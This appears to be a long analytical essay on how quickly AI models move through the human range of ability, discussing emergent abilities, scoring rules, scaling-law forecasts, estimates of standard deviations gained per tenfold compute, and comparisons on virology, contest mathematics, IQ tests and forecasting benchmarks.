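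Machines pass through the human range at very different times on different tasks. They passed the top of that range in arithmetic long before anyone trained a language model. But in July 2026, all six models tested in *An Exam for Active Observers* scored zero at counting tangled loops, while the three people tested made no mistakes, so the models had not yet entered the human range on that task.

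Dearnaley argues that language models' uneven abilities make them appear to cross the human range more slowly than they do. Leading models' scores on one IQ test, whose questions are supposed to be absent from their training data, rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. Dearnaley puts the pace at 15 to 20 points a year but treats that as a lower bound, with an overall guess nearer 50 points a year.

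A test designed for people mixes questions that models can answer early with others that they can answer only much later. The total score therefore takes longer to rise than success on any single question does, as in Grace's example of skills that start improving at different times.

This argument assumes that a model has an underlying level of intelligence that its total score understates. People who reject that assumption have no reason to correct the slower figure. An employer who needs all the skills on the test has to wait until a model has the last of them.

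### What an average can predict

The main reply to this view is that averages are useful despite the spread. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily enough for researchers to detect a change in its pace. Developers have also used averages to make forecasts. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

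On individual problems, performance sometimes gets worse as models grow. OpenAI therefore sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and predicted the average for each group. The predictions were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is in line with what Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later found about easy tasks.

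Zhou and colleagues are more sceptical of averages. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, the school mathematics competition that Ord used, but this figure alone is not enough to predict which problems it would solve. They add that such an average is a poor guide to performance even on other mathematics benchmarks.

Averages may be better for comparing models with one another than for comparing models with people. GPT-4 did at least as well as GPT-3.5 on nearly every exam that OpenAI reported, so someone who knew only their averages could have picked the better model for most new tasks. But they could not have predicted whether GPT-4 would beat a typical human candidate, which it did easily on GRE Verbal but not on Codeforces. Even if one common factor explained most of the differences between models, the same factor might not explain the differences between people.

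### A neutral measure

Another argument is that the jagged profile comes from the tests. People design exams around the things they care about, but a language model learns to predict every word, important or not. In the sentence "The plane landed in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", a person would think "Kenya" the most important word to get right, but training penalizes an equally bad guess at "landed" just as much.

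On a measure that counts every word equally, even GPT-2 was ahead of people, and GPT-4 was further ahead. One person who made this argument compared GPT-4 to a science-fiction author who wants only to write better stories and ends up rivalling the top scientists in every field. On this account, models had passed the human range before most people had heard of them, and GPT-4's exam results were a by-product of a much greater ability that exams don't measure. The same person argued that anyone who expected AI to become deadly once its intelligence passed the human level on some objective measure should take into account that people are still alive.

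But counting every word equally is also a choice. It favours word prediction, which developers train models to do and people hardly ever practise. It also counts a correct guess at "the" as much as a correct answer to a hard problem, if both were equally unlikely. A measure based on counting tangled loops would have just as little to do with what people care about, and it would rank the same models last.

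## Whether steady gains in prediction become steady gains in skill

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but users care about what a model can do. The four views differ on how lower loss affects skill. People who expect a fast crossing tend to think that a small improvement in prediction can bring a large jump in skill, while people who expect a gradual one think that skill rises about as steadily as loss falls. If jumps are common, an employer could see one model fail completely at a task and the next do it better than the staff.

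### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near the level of random guessing while compute grows many times over, and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Task | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) | Parameters |
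|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The Word in Context test shows that scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

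The size a model needs to beat chance on a given task can vary between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might explain the difference.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, with independent errors. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model succeeds with probability p^10.

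| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds an average of only 1.5 correct steps out of ten, but it makes a perfect answer more than five times as likely. Someone who saw only the rate of perfect answers would think the model had suddenly learned to solve the problem.

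Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated many more test questions, because a success rate of one in a thousand looks like zero on a test of a hundred questions. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

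The pattern held across BIG-Bench, where two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The three researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. A network that steadily got better at recognising handwritten digits appeared to improve suddenly when it got credit only for getting several in a row right.

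Chance may have contributed too. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations to search for a sudden rise. But Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can't have such abilities.

### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

For many purposes, it is right to give no credit for a partly correct answer. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Wei defended the earlier reports by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. If an invoice has one wrong digit in the total, the customer is still billed the wrong amount. In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, pointed out that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the explanation doesn't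 show which scores will jump or when.

The explanation also doesn't account for how fast a score climbs. In the ten-step example, raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.99 means cutting the loss per step by a factor of 22, from 0.223 nats to 0.010. If that loss shrank by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in Hoffmann's formula, the score would take almost nine tenfold increases to rise from 11% to 90%. The score on a twenty-step problem would start to climb about two tenfold increases later but would climb no faster. The scoring rule can explain why a score stays near zero while a model is improving. But for the score to rise sharply within one or two tenfold increases, errors on that task must fall much faster than the average loss on text.

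Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring rules as an explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete, partly because emergent abilities also appear on tasks that only require choosing between options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using scores that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain value. This may be because models that can answer a question in another format still score at chance until they learn to reply with the letter of an option.

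Luck in training can also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting parameters and the order of their data. On an addition task, the networks' scores fell into two clusters, even when the measure was continuous. The chance of learning a skill may therefore rise steadily with model size, even though each training run either learns it or doesn't. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

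In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a smooth loss can hide thresholds. They trained small neural networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. In their theory, a network with limited capacity keeps the features that most reduce its average loss. A feature's value is therefore how often its task occurs multiplied by how much of the task it explains, so the network learns rare or complicated tasks last.

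Small networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, but training on the common tasks overwrote what they had learned. Training ten times longer didn't help. Larger networks had already mastered the common tasks, so further training on those tasks barely changed their parameters, and knowledge of the rare task could build up. Total loss fell smoothly as network size increased. Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into the training text of real language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and again only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks.

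This supports the idea that models gain the hard abilities during the last small reductions in loss, which is part of the case for a quick crossing. But the threshold applies to learning a task from a mixture of text, where the task competes with everything else in the mixture. Huang and colleagues note that developers can often teach a small model the missing task directly afterwards.

### Smooth averages made of abrupt tasks

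Even if every task has a steep curve, an average over many tasks can rise steadily. Suppose that the chance of success on each of five tasks follows a logistic curve and goes from 10% to 90% with one tenfold increase in compute. Each task is harder than the one before and needs ten times as much compute for the same chance of success. Six models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, would then score as follows (in percent):

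| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 98 |

The average score rises about 20 points with each model, so it is easy to extrapolate. But a company that needs only task 4 gets no successes from models A to C, a 10% success rate from D and a 90% success rate from E. If ordinary workers succeed at task 4 half the time, models go from nearly useless to clearly better than the workers between D and E.

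How smoothly the average rises depends on which tasks the test's designers chose. If all five were as hard as task 3, the average would jump from 10% to 90% between models C and D. Scores on a benchmark of similarly hard problems may therefore stay flat for years and then rise quickly to near the maximum.

### How well researchers can predict task scores

If skill follows loss, researchers should be able to forecast it. The forecast of GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming problems worked partly because of the quantity that OpenAI chose to predict:

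−average of ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. For a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts, −ln(pass rate) is 6.9, and for one that it solves once in ten it is 2.3. The formula therefore registers progress long before a model usually succeeds.

The method works only if every small model solves a problem at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where an ability might have appeared suddenly. The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, whatever its outcome. Performance had worsened as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

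Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the cost of training new models by using about a hundred that were already public. Their method has three steps:

1. They reduce each model's results on standard benchmarks to three numbers, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Among 77 models, the three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in results.
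2. Within a family of models, these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.
3. They fit a logistic curve that relates the three numbers to success on a new task, using only weaker models, and extend it to stronger ones.

Ruan's team tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including multiplication and unscrambling words. The results lay on smooth but steep curves, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin. The earlier graphs showed few models, and with five models spread over several tenfold increases in compute, a steep curve is hard to tell from a jump.

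Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves held up well. The method's weakness is that it predicts how a new model will do on one task from its results on other benchmarks, so the model usually has to exist already.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The paper re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve when plotted against loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. As loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

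Small details of the experiment could change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one project but rose cleanly in another that used the same training text. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in one project because its models were too similar in loss. Many of these models were small (at most a billion parameters in one of the two projects), so some of the irregularity may come from models that could hardly do the tasks. The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for leading models, but it is a good reason not to assume that a particular task will follow a smooth curve.

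Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows by tracing how the scores are calculated. Suppose training raises the probability a model gives to the right answer from 2% to 4%, and the probability it gives to a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the right one.

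On one science exam, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Measuring that probability relative to the other options reduced the share to about 40%, and marking answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Giving partial credit did not restore it. Schaeffer's later work thus qualifies his earlier paper by showing that partial credit can remove a sudden jump in scores without making the scores predictable.

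Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Developers change their data from one model to the next, so a curve fitted to old models may not apply to new ones.

### Seven thousand models

The largest test of predictability concerns the best models instead of typical ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang and colleagues used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted logistic curves to models from one period and checked the curves against models from the next, usually three months later.

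If a curve is right, 98% of the new models should score below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. Over all six, the average error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. These figures are less precise than they sound, because a curve drawn far too high would have every new model below it and still miss by only 2 points. On a measure that also penalises curves for being too high, the logistic curves did about a fifth better than the flat line.

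Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, new models kept scoring above the curve. The top score among models with 13 billion parameters rose from an estimated 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end, a gain that a forecast based on compute alone would have missed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the top score at that size rose only from 15% to 52%.

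Outside mathematics, curves fitted to models released by March 2025 also held for the open models (those anyone can download) released in the following year. But the three-month tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. They are better evidence about what developers can do with that much compute than about what will happen when someone trains a model larger than any before.

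### A skill on which models passed people

Few of these studies include people. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave the same short stories to models and to 48 people. In a typical story, someone tidying a room puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The reader has to say where the key is. The harder stories have more objects, places and moves.

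When people had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complex ones they saw. When they chose between two answers, it fell from 89% to 76%. The position of the object in the story made no clear difference, so the difficulty seems to come from how much a reader has to keep in mind.

The Pythia models are a family trained on the same text at eight sizes. Their accuracy on the two-choice version rose steadily, from 53.5% (chance is 50%) at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Each tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The models reached the human average of about 79% at around 410 million parameters. Small models also did worse on complex stories than on simple ones, but the gap shrank with size. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored near 100% at every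 level of complexity.

On this task, ability passed smoothly through the human average, but the model size at which this happens depends heavily on the test. In an earlier test, models had to track objects moved between numbered boxes, and models with up to 175 billion parameters failed entirely. Someone who relied on that test would have concluded that the skill appeared suddenly in models more than 400 times as large as the Pythia model that matched people on the stories.

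The human scores are probably lower than they could be. People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, limits that Drożdż and Heilbron chose partly to prevent note-taking. With notes and unlimited time, most adults would presumably get nearly everything right. The comparison is also with the average person, so it doesn't show how much more the models had to improve to surpass the best people.

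Language skills do not all improve together. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models on 1,761 pairs of Quebec French sentences, with one correct sentence and one containing an error in each pair. Average accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size towards the level of twelve native speakers, but all the models did badly on the kinds of error that depend on meaning.

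### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train a series of models, closely spaced in size, on the same data, so that differences in skill could not come from differences in text. It would train each size several times with different random seeds to distinguish a real threshold from a lucky run. Every model would attempt each problem thousands of times, because a success rate of one in a thousand is often the only early sign of an ability. People ranging from beginners to experts would attempt the same problems, which almost no existing study has arranged.

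*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a claimed jump is more convincing if it still appears when researchers change the scoring rule, the selection of questions and the wording of the prompt, and if they can find the mechanism inside the model that produces it.

Developers can't afford to train their largest models many times, so the practical way to test whether skill rises steadily near the top of the human range is to forecast it. Before training, a developer could publish the expected rate of correct complete answers on each of several hundred tasks, including some that no existing model can do. If most of the forecasts proved accurate, skill would be rising smoothly through the human range. If they were right on average but far off on many tasks, people could expect steady progress overall but would have little warning about any particular job.

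## How fast models have climbed the human ranking

Developers rarely publish forecasts that detailed, but they do publish exam results. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same exams, so their percentiles show how far GPT-4 moved up the human ranking. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used those percentiles to estimate how many standard deviations (SDs) models gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute.

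### From percentiles to a speed

The LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, shows how the calculation works:

1. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile, which on a bell curve is 0.25 SDs below the average.
2. GPT-4 scored at about the 83rd percentile, which is 0.95 SDs above the average.
3. The difference between the two is 1.2 SDs.

Greenblatt used the text-only version of GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 was also text-only. With image input, GPT-4 reached the 88th percentile, which would make the gain 1.4 SDs.

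By the same method, GPT-4 gained about 0.5 SDs on the SAT (a university entrance exam), 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.4 on the verbal part and 1.9 on AP Calculus. The AP Calculus figure comes from two broad percentile ranges, so the true gain could be as low as 1.3. The average gain across these exams and the LSAT is 1.2 SDs, but a different choice of exams would have given a different average. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 rose from about the 32nd percentile to at least the 99th on the semifinal of the American biology olympiad, a gain of at least 2.8 SDs. It gained nothing on GRE writing.

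Greenblatt also estimated the gap in compute between the two models. GPT-3.5 had roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. He inferred that GPT-3.5 was about ten times smaller and had trained for about as long, which is a slightly inefficient use of compute. He therefore put the gap in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 tenfold steps. A gain of 1.2 SDs across that gap works out to between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per step, and he chose an estimate of about 1, with large error bars.

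Greenblatt found some further support in OpenAI's reasoning models. On Codeforces and on AIME, the school mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought a similar ratio was plausible between o1 and o1-preview.

A reader objected that these ratios cover only reinforcement learning. All three models also needed pre-training, which taught them much of the mathematics and programming that reinforcement learning then improved. Suppose that all three had the same pre-training, and that o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training. Reinforcement learning would then have added 10% to o1's pre-training compute and 1% to o1-preview's. Total compute would have only doubled from o1-preview to o3, while ability rose by 2 SDs. At that rate, a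 tenfold increase in total compute would raise ability by more than 6 SDs.

Greenblatt expected the error to be mild. Most of the gain on contest problems seems to come from reinforcement learning, and o1 had far less of it than was ideal. A developer who increased both kinds of compute in the best proportion might therefore still gain about 1 SD per step. The figure of 6 is certainly a bad guide to the future because, as Ord pointed out, reinforcement learning is no longer cheap to expand.

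Two other comparisons suggest a faster pace. Greenblatt got 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold step from brain size, and Grace's older calculation works out at about 3.3. He got 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute. But comparing moments within one run can make progress look too fast, and the program also searched through possible moves as it played. Greenblatt thought the gain might be closer to 1 SD per step without the search.

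He gave these comparisons less weight than the exam results, but they raised his estimate slightly. For the period after AI systems have automated AI research, he used 1.2 SDs per step.

### Where SDs and ranks part ways

Greenblatt proposed a second model, in which each tenfold step improves an AI system's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, at least once the system is in the top quarter. The table compares the two models for a system that starts at the 84th percentile of a profession of two million people. Ranks stop at the best person, so the table measures any performance beyond that in Earths. "Best of 10 Earths" means as good as the best person on ten planets like ours, each with its own two million professionals.

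| Tenfold steps | Gaining 1.2 SDs per step | Improving rank 20-fold per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317,000th | 317,000th |
| 1 | 28,000th | 16,000th |
| 2 | 670th | 790th |
| 3 | 4th | 40th |
| 4 | best of 150 Earths | 2nd |
| 5 | best of 390,000 Earths | best of 10 Earths |

The SD and rank-order models make similar predictions for the first two steps. After that, the SD model predicts a faster climb, because an SD is worth more places near the top. The system overtakes the best person after about 3.3 steps in the SD model and 4.2 in the rank-order model, a difference of less than a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The models' predictions differ far more after that point.

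Greenblatt distrusts ranks above the human level because of Go. A developer who trained a Go program today with 10^25 operations might land 3 to 8 orders of magnitude past the point where programs first beat the best human. At five orders of magnitude past it, the rank-order model puts the program level with the best player from 3.2 million Earths, but Greenblatt thinks the real program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The SD model allows for that, but at that level its SDs no longer describe real people. He guesses that human variation ends between 7 and 9 SDs above the median.

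### A virology test

Exams for the general public are poor measures of the upper part of the range. A test of hard virology questions does cover that part, because it compares each model's score with those of expert virologists. A reader of Greenblatt's essay fitted a straight line to six models' results by release date.

| Model | Release date in the series | Accuracy | Percentile among experts | SDs from average |
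|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 June 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 22 October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

The line rises by 0.90 SDs a year, but its first date is wrong. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023), five months after the date in the series. Correcting the date raises the slope to 1.14 SDs a year. The slope would be steeper if the testers used a later version of the model.

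Greenblatt assumes that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or 1.2 tenfold steps, so 1.14 SDs a year is just under 1 SD per tenfold step. That agrees closely with the exams, perhaps more closely than we should expect given how little is known about the growth of effective compute. If it grows fiftyfold a year, as Ho's best guess implies, the same series gives only about 0.7 SDs per step.

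The percentiles are also imprecise. A 1.8-point rise in accuracy between the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 moved the percentile from 75 to 89, while an 8.4-point rise between o1 and o3 moved it only from 89 to 94. This suggests that a model's percentile depends on the scores of a few experts. The reader extended the line to predict a model 6 SDs above the average expert around 2030, and the corrected slope would move that date to 2029. But the six data points stop at the 94th percentile, so they can't support a prediction that far above it.

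### IQ points

Dearnaley guesses 50 IQ points per tenfold step, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. IQ tests are scaled so that 15 points equal one SD, so his guess is 3.3 SDs per step, with a range of 1.7 to 6.7. That is much higher than Greenblatt's 1 SD, which is below even the low end of Dearnaley's range.

He reached the figure by comparing two sets of logistic curves. A person's chance of answering a single IQ question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, although some questions take 25 and others more than 70. A typical AI benchmark goes from 10% to 90% over about one tenfold step, although the range is half a step to two steps. If both curves describe the same kind of rise, 50 IQ points correspond to one tenfold step.

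A critic replied that a benchmark's designers determine the length of its curve. They don't release tests that models have already mastered, and they choose questions that should take models a while to master, so benchmarks might show similar curves however fast AI was improving. Dearnaley answered that the logarithm of compute is the natural scale because curves plotted against it are symmetrical and similar in width. This supports the choice of scale, but it doesn't show that the curve for a benchmark of mixed questions is as wide as the curve for a single IQ question.

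The direct measurements give lower numbers. Leading models gained 15 to 20 points a year, or 1.0 to 1.3 SDs, on the IQ test that Dearnaley cites. On the same test, Claude 5 Opus scored 130 and the smaller Claude 5 Sonnet scored 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If the price difference reflects the difference in size, and training data grew in proportion, Opus had about six times the training compute, and the 17-point gap implies a gain of about 21 points per tenfold increase in compute. But companies often train their smaller models on the output of larger ones. When they do, the smaller model performs better than its size would suggest, and the gap understates the effect of compute.

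Dearnaley treats the yearly gain as a lower bound because models' abilities are uneven. At exactly that rate, models would need four and a half to six years to cover the 90 points from 3 standard deviations below the human average to 3 above.

IQ may not mean much for a model, for two deeper reasons. First, an IQ score is a rank among people, and good data on people stop at about 145, so an IQ of 200 has no agreed meaning. Second, a model's IQ predicts its other abilities poorly. The leading score was about 125 by mid-2026, but none of the six models tested that July could count tangled loops.

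Whether a tenfold step adds 1 SD or 3.3 SDs matters a great deal for forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up its own research. In one forecasting model, a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments, so each SD multiplies that skill by about 1.5. A tenfold step would make an AI researcher's choices 1.5 times as good at Greenblatt's rate, and 4 times as good at Dearnaley's.

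### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored between the 45th and 66th percentiles of entrants on the AMC 12, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI extrapolated this range because the organisers had not yet published that year's percentiles. GPT-3.5 had scored between the 4th and 8th percentiles.

The best AMC entrants go on to AIME, where o3 scored about 88% in 2025. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. Both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, while five human contestants got full marks.

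Models went from the level of a middling AMC entrant to Olympiad gold in 28 months. If one AMC entrant in 10,000 could win gold, which is only a guess, they climbed about 3.6 standard deviations, or about 1.5 a year. That is faster than in virology, as one might expect in a subject with checkable answers.

After the Olympiad, there were no contests left in which models could move up the human ranking, and developers turned to unsolved problems. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. OpenAI released 377 further results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof while working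 with Claude.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after comparing the theorem it proves with the standard statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several independently written checkers.

These proofs put AI above the human range in one sense, since the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. It is harder to say where the model alone ranks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together. The October results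 are better evidence of the model's own ability, but they can't be given a percentile because nobody set mathematicians the same problems with a deadline.

Mathematicians also value explanation, and the record is weaker there. Alpöge's argument is more than 250,000 pages long when written out, and Torres notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it. On the day Alpöge's argument appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

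### Forecasting against the public and superforecasters

Forecasting has an advantage over exams as a test, because no model can have read the answers in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI systems how likely various events are. It uses the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The institute compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

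The median public forecast at first ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. A year later it had dropped to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match the superforecasters in late 2026. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute measured a gap of 0.017 and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

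In July the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models, so its result reflects the whole system rather than any single model. AI systems had already caught up with superforecasters in May on questions generated from data such as share prices, where it helps to look up a lot of past figures. In July Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern events without a close precedent.

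The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions, so it has to adjust everyone's scores for the difficulty of their questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that this compares improving models with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in saying so, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

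Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the current market price. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than that price, and none clearly beat it. A system could come close to superforecasters by mostly copying the market.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the first problem by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would be a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won.

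| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots fell further behind the professionals for most of the first year, then closed almost the whole gap within about a year. The summer difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Judging by the p-value of 0.935, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the professionals could have been well ahead or well behind. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

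In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view a year later. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but the leaderboard is public.

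ForecastBench and Metaculus give fairly similar dates. Language models were behind the public's median forecast around late 2024, and systems built on them were level with superforecasters or professionals by mid-2026. Pooling forecasts cancels out many individual mistakes, so each group's median forecast is harder to beat than a typical member's.

### Comparing the climbs

| Ability | From | To | Time taken |
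|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 43rd percentile of experts, November 2023 | 94th percentile, April 2025 | 17 months |
| Contest mathematics | About the median AMC 12 entrant, March 2023 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 28 months |
| Forecasting | Behind the public's median, about late 2024 | Level with superforecasters, July 2026 | Under 2 years |
| IQ test | About 90, early 2024 | About 125, mid-2026 | Just over 2 years |

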